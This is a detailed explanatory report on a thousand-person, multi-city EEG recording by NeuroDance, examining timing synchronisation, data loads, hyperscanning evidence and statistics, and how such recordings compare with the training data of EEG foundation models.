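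Satellite time avoids the internet. GPS and BeiDou satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time, and a receiver corrects for how long the signal took to arrive. An equipment specification from Tsinghua University requires a GPS and BeiDou unit whose once-a-second pulse is accurate to 30 nanoseconds. *G-SINC* lists cost, complexity and power consumption as drawbacks, and reception indoors is poor. Putting a receiver in each of a thousand headsets would make little sense, but one receiver per hall, with an antenna on the roof, could set a local clock for the headsets to follow.

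A hardware trigger sends the same pulse to every device, and each device marks it in its recording. Huang, Huan and colleagues (2023) built a wireless version for ten people, described in *A wearable group-synchronized EEG system for multi-subject brain–computer interfaces*. A light sensor detects a flash on a screen, and a transmitter broadcasts a radio signal to all ten amplifiers. The signal took about 4 ms to arrive, an almost constant delay that analysts can subtract, and the part that varied averaged 0.9 ms. Some of the researchers were in Tsinghua's biomedical engineering department, so the method was known at the university NeuroDance's core team came from. But the system was designed for users about 10 metres apart and could not reach another city without some other link.

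LSL can do about as well with software alone, at least over short distances. In a ten-minute test by Kothe and colleagues, an EEG amplifier and a muscle recorder on the same laptop agreed to within about 0.5 ms (one standard deviation) after correction. *Everyday Activity Science and Engineering Table Setting Dataset*, which used LSL to record people laying a table, reports average jitter of 0.98 ms in the time stamps. However, LSL's developers built it for local networks and say they did not aim to make an internet-scale system. One of their larger recordings had over 40 data streams, and they stress-test the software with hundreds.

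| Method | Accuracy | Difficulty with a thousand headsets in several cities |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | about 1 ms over the internet | unequal delays between sites |
| PTP | under 0.001 ms on suitable equipment | needs special hardware along the route |
| Satellite time | 0.00003 ms at the receiver (specified) | poor reception indoors, cost and power |
| Radio trigger | 0.9 ms on average, after subtracting a constant 4 ms | short range |
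| LSL | about 0.5 to 1 ms | built for local networks |

The satellite figure is for a pulse leaving a receiver, while the LSL test compared signals that had already passed through two instruments. Both figures could be right for the same system, in which case nearly all of the remaining error would arise between the receiver and the electrodes.

### What "millisecond-level" leaves open

快科技 reports that the July system's timing-calibration algorithm cancels differences in network delay between places, but does not explain how. That sounds more like an exchange of messages, as in NTP, than a satellite receiver in every headset. The system could also combine the two, with satellite time in each hall and messages from there to the headsets.

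Even if "millisecond-level" means 1 ms, that could be an average or a worst case, and the two differ greatly with a thousand devices. If the clock errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 ms, the earliest and latest clocks will typically differ by about 6.5 ms. The figure could also apply to headsets in one hall or in different cities, and to the first minute or the whole session.

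It is also unclear whether it describes the timing of the clocks or of the signals. If two headsets have perfectly matched clocks but one holds each reading for 30 ms before timestamping it, their recordings will be 30 ms out of alignment, even though the synchronisation software reports no error.

Vague timing figures are common in this field. XJTLU's listing for its Neuracle amplifier gives "event synchronization" of under 1 ms without defining the term. Huang and colleagues report 237 microseconds in their abstract, but that was the smallest error in 30 repeated tests, about a quarter of the average. Kim, Jun and Nam (2026) are unusually clear in *A reproducible EEG hyperscanning dataset for triadic social decision-making*. They recorded three people at a time and set their software to stop if its delay exceeded 2 ms. It never stopped, but they point out that 2 ms was a tolerance, not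 a measured error between devices. They ran no hardware test, so they cannot give the average or maximum error.

NeuroDance could run such a test without another thousand volunteers. It would need a few dozen headsets in each city and a pulse generator at each site. The generators would be set by satellite time and wired to the headsets' electrode inputs. After an hour, the differences between the pulses' recorded times would include the combined errors from clocks, buffers and drift.

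### What timing errors do to the data

The damage depends on how fast the wave is. A delay δ shifts a wave of frequency f by a phase of

φ = 360° × f × δ

so 1 ms is 3.6° at 10 hertz and 14.4° at 40 hertz. For the alpha rhythm, an error of 1 ms hardly matters. An error of 10 ms shifts it by 36°, and shifts a 40-hertz wave by 144°, which makes two waves that were in step look almost opposite.

A constant timing error does limited harm, because two people's waves can still keep a steady relation to each other. It mainly misleads researchers who want to know whose activity came first. Uncorrected drift is worse, because a drift of 72 ms over an hour shifts a 10-hertz wave by about 259°. The phase-locking value, a common measure of how steady the relation is, runs from 0 to 1. For two perfectly locked waves, this drift would lower it from 1 to about 0.34.

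Jitter weakens averages. Suppose that a thousand people's brains produce the same wave in response to the same sound, but that each recording has its own random timing error δ. One recording then contains

cos(2πf(t − δ)) = cos(2πft) cos(2πfδ) + sin(2πft) sin(2πfδ)

If early and late errors are equally likely, the second term averages to zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of cos(2πfδ) is exp(−(2πfσ)²/2), and the amplitude of the averaged wave is multiplied by that factor.

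| Timing error σ | Wave left at 2 Hz | at 10 Hz | at 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | almost 100% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 5 ms | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 ms | 99% | 82% | 4% |
| 50 ms | 82% | under 1% | none |

Adding more people does not restore any of the lost wave. *A two for one special*, a guide to recording two people with one amplifier, warns that even tens of milliseconds of variation in the timing between the EEG and the stimulus can make averaged responses uninterpretable. The table shows the same for the faster parts of a response, but the slowest parts would mostly survive.

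A system accurate to 1 ms would be good enough for nearly any EEG analysis, and one accurate to 10 ms would still be good enough for alpha and slower rhythms. But an error of a second would be acceptable when comparing only how strong people's alpha rhythm is from one minute to the next.

### When people see the same thing at different times

Even with perfect clocks, researchers would know when each reading was taken but not when each person saw or heard something. If the Guangdong participants followed the Beijing launch on a livestream, the stream's delay could easily have been a larger problem than clock error.

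Streaming services cut video into short segments, and each viewer's player stores some before it starts, to guard against interruptions. Two people watching the same stream can therefore be several seconds apart. Even if their EEG clocks agreed to the millisecond, a gap of three seconds, or about 30 cycles of the alpha rhythm, would line up one person's response to a punchline with another's response to the set-up.

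Analysts need to measure the delay between recordings separately from the brain responses. If they instead shift the recordings until the responses match best, any similarity they then report will be inflated, because even unrelated signals look more alike at their best-matching shift.

One solution is to send everyone the video file in advance and have each player start it at a set time on the shared clock, logging when it shows each frame. Screens and loudspeakers still add delays, so laboratories record the stimulus itself. *Joint recording of EEG and audio signals in hyperscanning and pseudo-hyperscanning experiments* (Pérez, Monahan and Lambon Ralph, 2021) recommends recording the sound along with the EEG, which shows when the sound began. For pictures, a light sensor can record when each one appears. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026)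 used one sensor on a tablet and another on a monitor, and a patch of each screen flashed with every pen stroke or cue. The sensors fed into the EEG amplifier, so the flashes were on the same clock as the brain waves. They revealed delays of up to 80 ms in a set-up that was already running LSL.

Even within a single hall, people hear the same sound at different times, because sound takes about 100 ms to travel 34 metres. Someone at the back may hear a word a full alpha cycle after someone beside the loudspeaker, though both see the speaker's lips move at almost the same moment. The organisers could correct for this if they had noted where each person sat.

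### A thousand streams at once

EEG data are small compared with video. NeuroDance has not given the July figures, but suppose that each headset has 8 channels and takes 250 readings a second, with 3 bytes per reading. OpenBCI's *Cyton 生物信号传感电路板(8通道)*, a circuit board popular with hobbyists and researchers, has the same number of channels and the same rate. The load is then

1,000 × 8 × 250 × 3 = 6,000,000 bytes a second

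or 6 megabytes. That is 48 megabits a second, which a good home broadband line can carry, and it adds up to 21.6 gigabytes an hour. Doubling the sampling rate to 500, as on the Enobio 8, doubles both.

In the system that Huang and colleagues built, each amplifier takes 1,000 sets of readings a second and packs each set into 35 bytes, of which 24 are EEG from eight channels. The other 11 bytes mark the start of the set and hold its number, any trigger and the battery status. A thousand such amplifiers would produce 35 megabytes a second. To reduce network overhead, each amplifier sends 40 sets at a time in a 1,400-byte packet, just under the usual limit of 1,500 bytes.

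The radio band that the headsets in a hall share is the tighter constraint. If each headset sends a packet every 40 ms, a thousand headsets send 25,000 packets a second. At LSL's default rate, they would also make about 2,000 clock exchanges a second. Kothe and colleagues found that on a busy wireless network these exchanges can themselves overload the system and leave gaps in the data. They suggest different settings for such networks.

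Some packets will get lost, and the protocol determines whether they are sent again. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) resends a packet until the other side confirms it, so the data arrive complete but sometimes late. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) sends each packet only once, even if it is lost. Huang and colleagues used TCP for the EEG and UDP for showing results on the screen. Resending is harmful for clock messages because, as Mills and colleagues point out, a retry adds delay to what the message is meant to measure.

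An unnoticed gap does more damage than the missing readings themselves, because software that joins the two ends moves everything after the gap earlier. Losing ten readings at 250 a second shifts the rest of the recording by 40 ms, or 144° of a 10-hertz cycle, and losing 1 per cent of an hour shifts the end by 36 seconds. Numbering the packets prevents this, since a jump from 5,000 to 5,003 shows that two are missing and the software can leave a blank of the right length. But a two-byte counter that goes up every millisecond starts again after about 65 seconds, so it can't show how much is missing after a longer break.

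LSL keeps unsent data in a buffer and reconnects automatically, even if a device's network address has changed, but the buffer may fill up after a few minutes. Storing everything on the headset is a more reliable backup. An hour of 8-channel EEG at the rate above takes only 21.6 megabytes, and Neuroelectrics' Enobio systems have a memory card slot for offline recording. The server can then retrieve missing packets later, or the organisers can copy all the cards after the event and use the network only to compare clocks. NeuroDance could have had a poor connection on the day without losing any EEG if its headsets store their own data.

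## What recording many people at once can show, and whether this was a first

What the July demonstration can show depends on what the thousand people were doing, because some comparisons between brains don't require recording people at the same time. To study how people respond to a film, researchers can record viewers one at a time, even weeks apart, and then align each recording with the film. They can't study a conversation this way, because both speakers have to be present.

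### Shared stimulus or real interaction

Hyperscanning means recording the brains of two or more people at the same time, usually while they interact. Aarhus University's project page *Large-scale Ear-EEG Hyperscanning* traces the method back to fMRI recordings of two people and says that most studies have recorded fewer than ten. To study a conversation, researchers need to record both people at once, because each person keeps changing what the other hears.

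Inter-subject correlation measures how similarly different people's brain signals rise and fall during the same stimulus. For two people, i and j, it is

r_ij = cov(x_i, x_j) ÷ (σ_i σ_j)

where x_i and x_j are the two EEG signals, cov is their covariance (how much they vary together), and σ_i and σ_j are their typical sizes. The result is 1 if the signals rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a group, analysts can average over all the pairs.

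Suppose that each person's signal consists of a response that everyone shares, of typical size σ_s, plus noise of typical size σ_n that is unrelated to anyone else's. The expected correlation is then

r = σ_s² ÷ (σ_s² + σ_n²)

With a 5-microvolt response and 20 microvolts of noise, the correlation between two people's signals is 25 ÷ 425, or about 0.06. Because even a clear shared response gives such a weak correlation, researchers often use correlated component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of electrodes that makes people's signals most alike. Since this method searches for the best match, it will find some similarity even in unrelated recordings, so its results need to be compared with results from scrambled data.

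The formula doesn't use the date of the recording. Each person's file has to line up with the film, but the headsets don't have to be synchronized with one another.

A live event is an intermediate case. The audience mostly responds to the stage, much as film viewers respond to a screen, but people also hear one another laugh, and the performers react to the audience. Because performers can't repeat a show exactly, simultaneous recording is the only way to capture many people's responses to it, even if those people hardly affect one another.

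The July audience probably belongs here if it was watching the launch. Participants in Guangdong could have responded to the stage in Beijing over a video link, but they could have affected it only if the link ran both ways. If everyone worked through the same task on a screen, NeuroDance could have recorded them on a thousand different days and learned almost as much, though it would have taken longer. If they sat with their eyes closed, the session was a thousand separate recordings made at the same time. The commentary on 中金在线 suggests that recording a thousand people together adds group interaction and real-life settings to existing data, but that would be true only if the participants interacted.

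### What a dozen viewers can predict

Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, recorded EEG from 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. They compared the similarity of the viewers' brain responses during each of the episode's 190 scenes with the number of tweets the scene had drawn during the original broadcast. The correlation was 0.40, so similarity accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in (log) tweet rates. Similarity correlated more strongly, at 0.60, with the size of the television audience from minute to minute.

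They then showed 12 people 20 Super Bowl adverts. The more alike the viewers' brain responses to an advert were, the higher the public had rated it in a large online survey, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation with the 12 viewers' own ratings was only 0.51, and a simulation suggested that the small number of viewers could not explain the gap. The researchers guess that individual tastes depend on slower, more personal reactions, which average out across a large public and leave the quick response that most people share.

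The sample here is effectively 20 adverts, and the plausible range for the main correlation ran from 0.50 to 0.92. Other studies have had mixed results. In *Cortical Response Similarities Predict which Audiovisual Clips Individuals Viewed* (2015), Bridwell, Roth and colleagues could tell which clip people had watched from the similarity of their responses, but found no relation between that similarity and how much people liked the clip. A later study of television commercials, *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* (2023), did predict the preferences of a large audience, but it used how consistently each viewer responded to repeated showings.

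If the method works, it works with a dozen people and a recording of the advert, so advertisers have no obvious need for a thousand headsets running at once.

### Recording people together

The largest recent published recording of a live audience is much smaller than the July recording. *Delta-band audience brain synchrony tracks engagement with live and recorded dance* (Rai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on three audiences at a contemporary dance piece. Up to 23 people at once wore 32-electrode wireless EEG systems, and the analysis covered 59 people in all. Similarity between audience members' brain activity was strongest in the slow delta band, at 1 to 4 cycles per second, and was highest when the dancers interacted directly with the audience.

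They checked these results against 1,000 randomised versions of the data, in which people's recordings no longer lined up in time. Delta-band similarity was higher than in the randomised data in 17 separate stretches of the first show, 40 of the second and 91 of the third. In a harder test, they compared each show with two and a half minutes of EEG from before it, when the audience was resting. In the third show, 9 of 21 sections scored higher than rest, but only one section did in the second show. In the first, every section scored lower.

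The researchers attributed the first show's result to unexpectedly high similarity in the resting data. But they recorded each person individually at rest, so high similarity scores there are unlikely to reflect a shared experience. They more likely came from artefacts or from the method's search for a best match, either of which could also have raised the scores during the shows.

They found less similarity among people who watched a video of the third show alone in a laboratory. Being alone may not be the reason, because those people also watched a screen instead of live dancers. Group screenings could have separated the effect of being alone from the effect of watching a screen, but the cinema groups were too small for the same analysis, and a data-streaming fault lost all the EEG from a screening in a dance studio.

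A school class is easier to record repeatedly. *Brain-to-Brain Synchrony Tracks Real-World Dynamic Group Interactions in the Classroom* (Dikker, Wan and colleagues, 2017) describes recording 12 students with 14-channel headsets during 11 biology lessons over a term. The students preferred videos and discussions to lectures and being read to, and their brain signals were more alike during the activities they preferred. Students who said they were more focused on a given day had brain signals more like the group's that day. However, their daily ratings did not correlate with the group's similarity, and their end-of-term ratings predicted nothing beyond what the teaching style already explained.

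The studies with the most people took place at art festivals. *'My Virtual Dream'* (Kovacevic, Ritter and colleagues, 2015) describes recordings of 577 visitors to a dome in Toronto on the night of 5 October 2013, made in 29 sessions of about 20 people. The visitors played a computer game by relaxing and concentrating while headsets measured their alpha and beta rhythms. The recordings of 523 people, or 91 per cent, were fully usable. The researchers detected changes in brain rhythms after only about a minute of practice, which required a large sample. But they compared each person's brain activity under different instructions and left out the part of the game in which players tried to match one another, so recording 20 people at a time was mainly a quick way of getting that sample.

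*Crowdsourcing neuroscience* (Dikker, Michalareas and colleagues, 2021) describes an installation called the Mutual Wave Machine, which went to 14 museums, festivals and other sites over five years. About 4,800 people used it, two at a time. Each pair sat face to face for ten minutes while patterns of light grew brighter as their EEG signals became more alike. The researchers analysed data from only two sites. At a museum in Athens, 1,568 people (784 pairs) took part, and 307 pairs remained after checks. The researchers excluded 331 pairs for missing questionnaires and 145 for short or faulty EEG recordings. At a Dutch festival, 53 of 115 pairs remained. The published results therefore come from 720 people, or 15 per cent of those who used the installation.

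### Was it a world first?

The "world first" in the television text on 第一财经 combines size, simultaneity and distance, and earlier recordings match parts of it.

| Recording | People in total | Most at the same moment | Places | Timing, where known | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School class, Dikker and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 1 | – | journal paper |
| My Virtual Dream, Kovacevic and colleagues | 577 | 20 | 1 | data arrived in bursts of about 140 ms | journal paper |
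| Mutual Wave Machine, Dikker and colleagues | about 4,800 | 2 | 14, at different times | live display matched data by arrival time | journal paper and website |
| Live dance, Rai and colleagues | 59 analysed | 23 | 1 | – | journal paper and open dataset |
| Theatre recordings, Tsinghua University | not given | not given | not given | not given | news item |
| July demonstration | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | at least 2 | "millisecond-level", undefined | press reports |

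The July demonstration recorded more than 40 times as many people at once as the dance study, but it was not the largest EEG study by total participants. The Mutual Wave Machine had almost five times as many. Laboratories in Britain and the United States had already synchronised brain recordings across distance during video calls, although they used near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen, instead of EEG.

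Other groups have claimed narrower firsts. In *Dataset of mobile EEG recordings from audiences watching a live dance performance*, Rai and Orgs (2025) say theirs is the first dataset of more than 15 people recorded simultaneously with wet electrodes in a natural setting. Tsinghua University called its theatre project China's first neuroaesthetics experiment in a real theatre. Shimmer Research announced in a press release, *NEUROLYNQ SHATTERS WORLD RECORD*, that it had monitored the "psychological arousal" of 90 people at once for a Netflix programme, twice its own previous record. Companies usually measure arousal from sweat or the pulse, so this was probably not an EEG recording.

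The Aarhus project hopes to record 50, 100 or more people at a lecture or concert, with sensors in and around the ear. If recording a hundred people is still a goal for researchers, a thousand would be a large jump. But a company could have run a similar event earlier without publishing the results. Firms that put headbands on whole classes of pupils, as BrainCo did, may also have large simultaneous recordings that nobody outside the firm has seen.

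This was probably the largest publicly announced EEG recording of people in more than one place at the same time, though that depends on how many of the thousand headsets produced usable data. Any stronger claim that it was a first would also require knowing the timing error, because starting a thousand recordings at roughly the same time is much easier than aligning them to the millisecond.

### Why brains can look synchronised

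Brains can look synchronised because people see, hear or do the same thing. Two people who watch the same flickering light will show the same rhythm over the visual cortex, even if they are in different cities, and people who tap to the same beat will show similar activity over the areas that control movement. Adrian Burgess in 2013, Antonia Hamilton in 2021 and Clay Holroyd in 2022 all raised versions of this objection to hyperscanning.

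Shared artefacts can have the same effect. A 5-microvolt signal from simultaneous blinking would give the same inter-subject correlation, 0.06, as a 5-microvolt shared brain response. Dikker and colleagues warned visitors to the Mutual Wave Machine not to read much into its lights, because electrical noise in the museum was likely to dominate them.

No known signal passes directly from one brain to another. The researchers who defend hyperscanning mostly accept this, and argue that interaction changes what people attend to and expect. In the classroom study, Dikker and colleagues wrote that synchrony is not a mechanism in itself. They think shared attention is the likely cause, because brain rhythms follow a sound or picture more closely when people attend to it. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a guide to portable brain imaging, favours mutual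 prediction. On this account, each person in an interaction performs actions and predicts the other's, and the brain uses overlapping systems for both. If Anna reaches for a cup and Ben expects her to, similar activity appears in both brains.

On either account, similarity between people's EEG signals could be real and informative without causing anything. The dispute is over whether it shows more than video and audio recordings would, and whether it affects how well people work together.

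### Ruling out the simpler explanations

One common check is to shuffle the pairs. Suppose Anna talks with Ben, and Carla with David, while the same music plays to both pairs. If Anna's EEG matches Ben's better than David's, the music alone can't explain it. But Anna and Ben also heard the same words, which David did not. Shuffling removes the effect of stimuli that every pair shared, but not of those that only one pair saw or heard. The time-shifting that Rai and colleagues used is a more basic check. It can rule out chance similarity between ongoing rhythms, but people who respond separately to the same dancer would still pass.

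Another approach is to ignore similarity that occurs at exactly the same instant. Electrical noise reaches both headsets together, while a person's response to someone else takes time. Dikker and colleagues used a measure called imaginary coherence for this. If the waves of two people keep a steady phase difference φ, and c is how steady it is on a scale from 0 to 1, the measure is

IC = c × |sin φ|

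Shared noise has φ = 0, so it scores zero however strong it is. A steady lag of 30° with c = 0.5 scores 0.25. Pairs who were more empathetic, felt closer, or made eye contact and moved together showed more coupling on this measure and on a related one based on changes in signal strength.

The measure depends on closely synchronized clocks. If two headsets' clocks are 5 ms apart, noise at 10 hertz appears with a phase difference of 18°. Since sin 18° is about 0.31, perfectly shared noise would look like moderate coupling. Even with synchronized clocks, the time sound takes to cross a hall can make one listener's brain appear to follow another's when both are only following the speaker.

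A study gives stronger evidence when it changes the interaction but keeps the stimulus the same. In the classroom study, students spent two minutes before each lesson in silent eye contact with an assigned partner. During the lesson, a student's EEG matched that partner's better than it matched another neighbour's or that of someone sitting farther away, though they all heard the same teacher. This is good evidence that contact between people made a difference, but partners may also have kept glancing at each other or moving alike.

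*Post-interaction neuroplasticity of inter-brain networks underlies the development of social relationship* (2024) dealt with this by measuring coupling before and after the interaction. For two minutes, two people faced each other and moved hand-held controllers in time with each other. Before and after, they sat back to back for a minute and moved the controllers freely. Because they couldn't see each other while back to back, any increase in coupling could not come from watching the partner at that moment. It could still come from a shared habit of movement they had just practised.

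Researchers have also tried to change the synchrony. They can pass weak alternating currents through two people's scalps at the same frequency, either in step or out of step. The two conditions feel much the same, so if people coordinate better when the currents are in step, the timing between their brains probably affects behaviour. This would be the most direct evidence against the claim that synchrony is only a by-product. But the currents impose a rhythm on both brains, and people in conversation may never synchronise that way on their own.

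Giving people feedback on their brain signals is a gentler alternative. *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, a 2024 review, describes pairs who meditated in virtual reality while the system responded to their EEG. The pairs' brain signals became more alike when the system also rewarded them for breathing in time with each other, but breathing together could itself have caused this.

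NeuroDance's two locations could help separate the effects of a shared room from those of a shared stimulus, which is harder with a single hall. If people in Beijing and Guangdong all saw the same thing, only those in the same city also shared a room. Any extra EEG similarity between people in the same city would then have to come from the room, including its noise, its sound delays and the people in it. Seating records could narrow this down further, since neighbours affect one another more than strangers seated far apart.

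### Half a million pairs

A thousand people form

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

pairs, which sounds like an enormous sample. But each person belongs to 999 of them, so one loose electrode can spoil 999 comparisons. A simple model of the similarity between persons i and j is

m_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where μ is the true average, a_i is how far person i tends to match everyone else, and e_ij is peculiar to that pair. Let σ_a² be the variance of the personal tendencies and σ_e² the variance peculiar to pairs. With N people, the average over all pairs has variance

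4σ_a² ÷ N + 2σ_e² ÷ (N(N − 1))

Personal tendencies shrink only with the number of people, while the peculiarities of pairs shrink with the number of pairs.

Suppose that the variance between pairs is 1, with each of the two people's tendencies contributing 0.1 and the pair itself 0.8. For a thousand people, the variance of the average is about 0.0004, and its standard error (its typical error from one sample to another) is about 0.02. An analyst who treated all the pairs as independent would get a standard error of 0.0014, which is about fourteen times too small. The average of the half-million pairs is only as precise as an average of about 2,500 independent pairs. If the true average were zero, a test that used the smaller standard error and was meant to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would give one about 89 per cent of the time.

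This problem also arises in small studies. Twelve students form only 66 pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the classroom study's test of eye contact imply 105 observations. Some pairs or students must have counted more than once, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the published p-value of 0.005 suggests.

Analysts can avoid the error by shuffling people instead of pairs. To compare Beijing with Guangdong, they would randomly label each of the thousand people "Beijing" or "Guangdong", recalculate every pair, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the one observed. If each place had only one hall, they still could not tell whether a difference came from the place or the hall. And if everyone watched the same launch, even a thousand people could not show whether the results would hold for other launches.

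A larger audience does help in comparing each person with the group. Averaging the other people's signals removes much of their noise, and the expected correlation between one person and that average is

σ_s² ÷ (√(σ_s² + σ_n²) × √(σ_s² + σ_n² ÷ (N − 1)))

With the same 5-microvolt response and 20 microvolts of noise, this is about 0.15 for 12 people, 0.23 for a hundred and 0.24 for a thousand, so most of the benefit comes from the first hundred people. The other 900 would be more useful for comparing subgroups, such as older and younger people or those who did and did not know the speaker.

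### Consensus and communication

NeuroDance hopes that recordings of groups could measure consensus, or how well people communicate. The research gives some support to a more modest aim, estimating how far an audience is attending to the same thing. People can share attention without agreeing. Two people may listen with equal concentration to a speech that delights one and infuriates the other, and the speaker's sharpest line may draw the strongest response from both. Dmochowski and colleagues made a similar point about their own results, since the tweets they counted included both praise and complaints.

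The dance study also gives reason for caution about judging a show by brain similarity. Similarity differed considerably between the three shows, and in the first it never rose above its level at rest, yet the three audiences' ratings of their experience did not differ. A company relying on similarity would have called the first show a failure, although its audience found it about as absorbing as the other two audiences found theirs.

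Communication is perhaps the more promising thing to study. If listeners follow an explanation, their brains should respond to it in similar ways, and the responses of those who stop following should become less like the rest of the group's. But everyone in a room can misunderstand a speaker in the same way, so researchers would have to check what people had understood.

NeuroDance could test both hopes with much smaller groups. It could record twenty or thirty meetings and ask everyone to vote privately and answer a short quiz at the end of each. It could settle on a method using half of the meetings, then try to predict the votes and quiz scores in the other half from EEG alone. The headsets would be worth the trouble only if EEG predicted these results better than a video of the same meetings and, for consensus, provided information that a show of hands does not.

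## Training AI models on brain recordings

NeuroDance recorded the July audience to collect training data for AI, and 快科技 reports that each session yields over a thousand hours of EEG. Research groups already train EEG foundation models, some on 80 times as much data. Their results suggest that the variety of the recordings and what the model has to learn from them matter at least as much as the number of hours.

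### Learning by filling gaps

Researchers first pretrain an EEG foundation model on a large number of recordings, most of them unlabelled, usually by having it fill in missing pieces of a recording. They then adapt it to a particular task with labelled examples. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) describes a full pretraining procedure.

They convert every recording to 200 readings a second and rescale it so that recordings with large voltages don't dominate. They then cut each channel into one-second patches that start 0.9 seconds apart. Ten seconds of EEG gives 11 patches per channel, or 88 from an eight-channel headset.

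The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, 512 in the base version. It adds a second list to this one, encoding the electrode's position on the head and the time of the patch. Without the second list, the network could not distinguish a patch recorded at the forehead from one at the back of the head.

Next, the training software hides 55 per cent of the patches. Signals are similar at neighbouring electrodes and from one second to the next, so the network could fill many scattered gaps by copying adjacent signals. To prevent this, REVE hides whole blocks. *PRISM* (2026), which follows the same design, describes picking a patch at random, hiding everything within 3 centimetres and 3 seconds of it, and repeating. On a small headset, most electrodes are more than 3 centimetres apart, so a block would usually cover a few seconds of a single channel.

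The network then reconstructs the hidden voltages from the visible patches. Its error, or loss, is

L = (1 ÷ |M|) × Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖₁

where M is the set of hidden patches, |M| is how many there are, pᵢ is the true list of voltages in patch i and p̂ᵢ is the network's guess. The sum runs over all the hidden patches, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If a patch had only three readings, 2, −1 and 0, and the network guessed 1, −1 and 2, its error would be 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Training adjusts the network's weights, a little at a time, to make L smaller.

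*S-CEReBrO* (2026) uses squared differences instead, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. A single jolt to an electrode can therefore outweigh a lot of ordinary EEG. El Ouahidi and colleagues chose absolute differences to avoid this.

After pretraining, researchers replace the part of the network that reconstructs voltages with a small classifier. To detect which movement someone is imagining, for example, they train the classifier on EEG with known labels, such as "left hand". They can freeze the rest of the network, which tests what it learned in pretraining, or fine-tune it by letting the labelled examples change all of its weights. On one test with four kinds of movement, where guessing would score 25 per cent, REVE scored 53.7 per cent frozen and 64.8 per cent fine-tuned. The same network without pretraining scored 54.1 per cent, so pretraining on unlabelled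 recordings added about 11 points to the fine-tuned score.

Some models, such as LaBraM, predict something other than voltages. Jiang, Zhao and Lu presented LaBraM, an early foundation model, in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (2024). *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) explains that a separate network first learns a fixed set of codes for patches, based on the patches' frequencies. LaBraM then predicts the code of each hidden patch, much as a language model predicts a missing word.

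Another approach is to train the network to predict its own internal description of the hidden patch. Much of a voltage trace is noise, and a network that has to reproduce it may learn the wrong things. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) reports that, with the same recordings and training time, this change raised average accuracy on 14 tasks from 40.5 to 50.4 per cent with frozen weights. That is a larger gain than most that researchers have obtained by adding hours of recordings. After fine-tuning, the gain was only 1.7 points, on nine tasks.

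### Different headsets

Pooling recordings is difficult because laboratories and hospitals put different numbers of electrodes in different places. LaBraM learns a code for each electrode name, which works only for positions in its training data. REVE calculates the code from the electrode's three coordinates and the time. Four frequencies for each of these four numbers give 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and the sine and cosine of each combination give the 512 numbers needed. Small random shifts in the coordinates during training make the network less sensitive to differences in head size and slightly misplaced headsets.

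*LUNA* instead compresses any number of channels into a fixed-size description, which also reduces the computation needed for dense caps. *BrainOmni* encodes the type and orientation of each sensor, so that one model can learn from both EEG and MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Such elaborate methods may be unnecessary. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) concludes that a fixed conversion from one layout to another is often enough.

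Using a thousand identical headsets avoids the problem until their data are combined with other recordings. But a model trained on data from only one type of headset may learn its quirks, such as its characteristic noise. No method of encoding electrode positions can recover activity from parts of the head where the headset has no electrodes.

### A thousand hours in proportion

In 2024, LaBraM's developers called their 2,500 hours of recordings the largest EEG dataset ever. *Gram* (2025) describes a model trained on 7,000 hours. According to the commentary on 中金在线, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Ruijin Hospital developed Gram, and about 3,922 of the hours came from the hospital. The commentary dates the model to 2026, but the paper appeared in April 2025.

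Training datasets have since grown much larger. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) presents INCEPT, trained on about 11,000 hours of recordings from one hospital archive in the United States. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), Pan, Yin and colleagues gathered almost every public dataset they could find into three collections. The largest, Molecule, has 79,910 hours.

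Sleep laboratories have more data because they record people all night. Thapa, He and colleagues (2024) trained SleepFM on over 100,000 hours of recordings. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports a successor trained on about 20 times as much. Both models also learn from heart and breathing signals.

The last column of the table assumes that a July-sized session yields exactly a thousand usable hours, which is generous.

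| Model | Year | Hours | People | Sources | July-sized sessions to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 2024 | over 2,500 | – | about 20 datasets | 2.5 |
| Gram | 2025 | 7,000 | – | 15 datasets | 7 |
| INCEPT | 2026 | about 11,000 | 14,987 | 1 hospital archive | 11 |
| S-CEReBrO | 2026 | over 25,000 | over 12,000 | hospital archive and smaller datasets | 25 |
| REVE | 2025 | 61,415 | 24,274 | 92 datasets | 61 |
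| LaBraM at Scale (Molecule) | 2026 | 79,910 | – | 505 datasets | 80 |
| SleepFM | 2024 | over 100,000 | over 14,000 | sleep recordings | 100 |
| SleepFM-2 | 2026 | over 2 million | 282,511 nights | 26 groups of participants | 2,000 |

SleepFM-2's total includes recordings used only for testing. Its developers trained it on 235,865 nights. A night's recording averages a little over seven hours, so one session's thousand hours equal about 140 nights. Ten of NeuroDance's own ND1000 sleep monitors could collect that much in two weeks. Matching SleepFM-2's training data would take about 1,700 sessions.

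Hours are also a flattering measure for a small headset, since a model learns from patches and each channel supplies its own. At REVE's rate of 1.1 patches a second, a thousand hours from eight channels gives

1,000 × 3,600 × 1.1 × 8 ≈ 32 million patches

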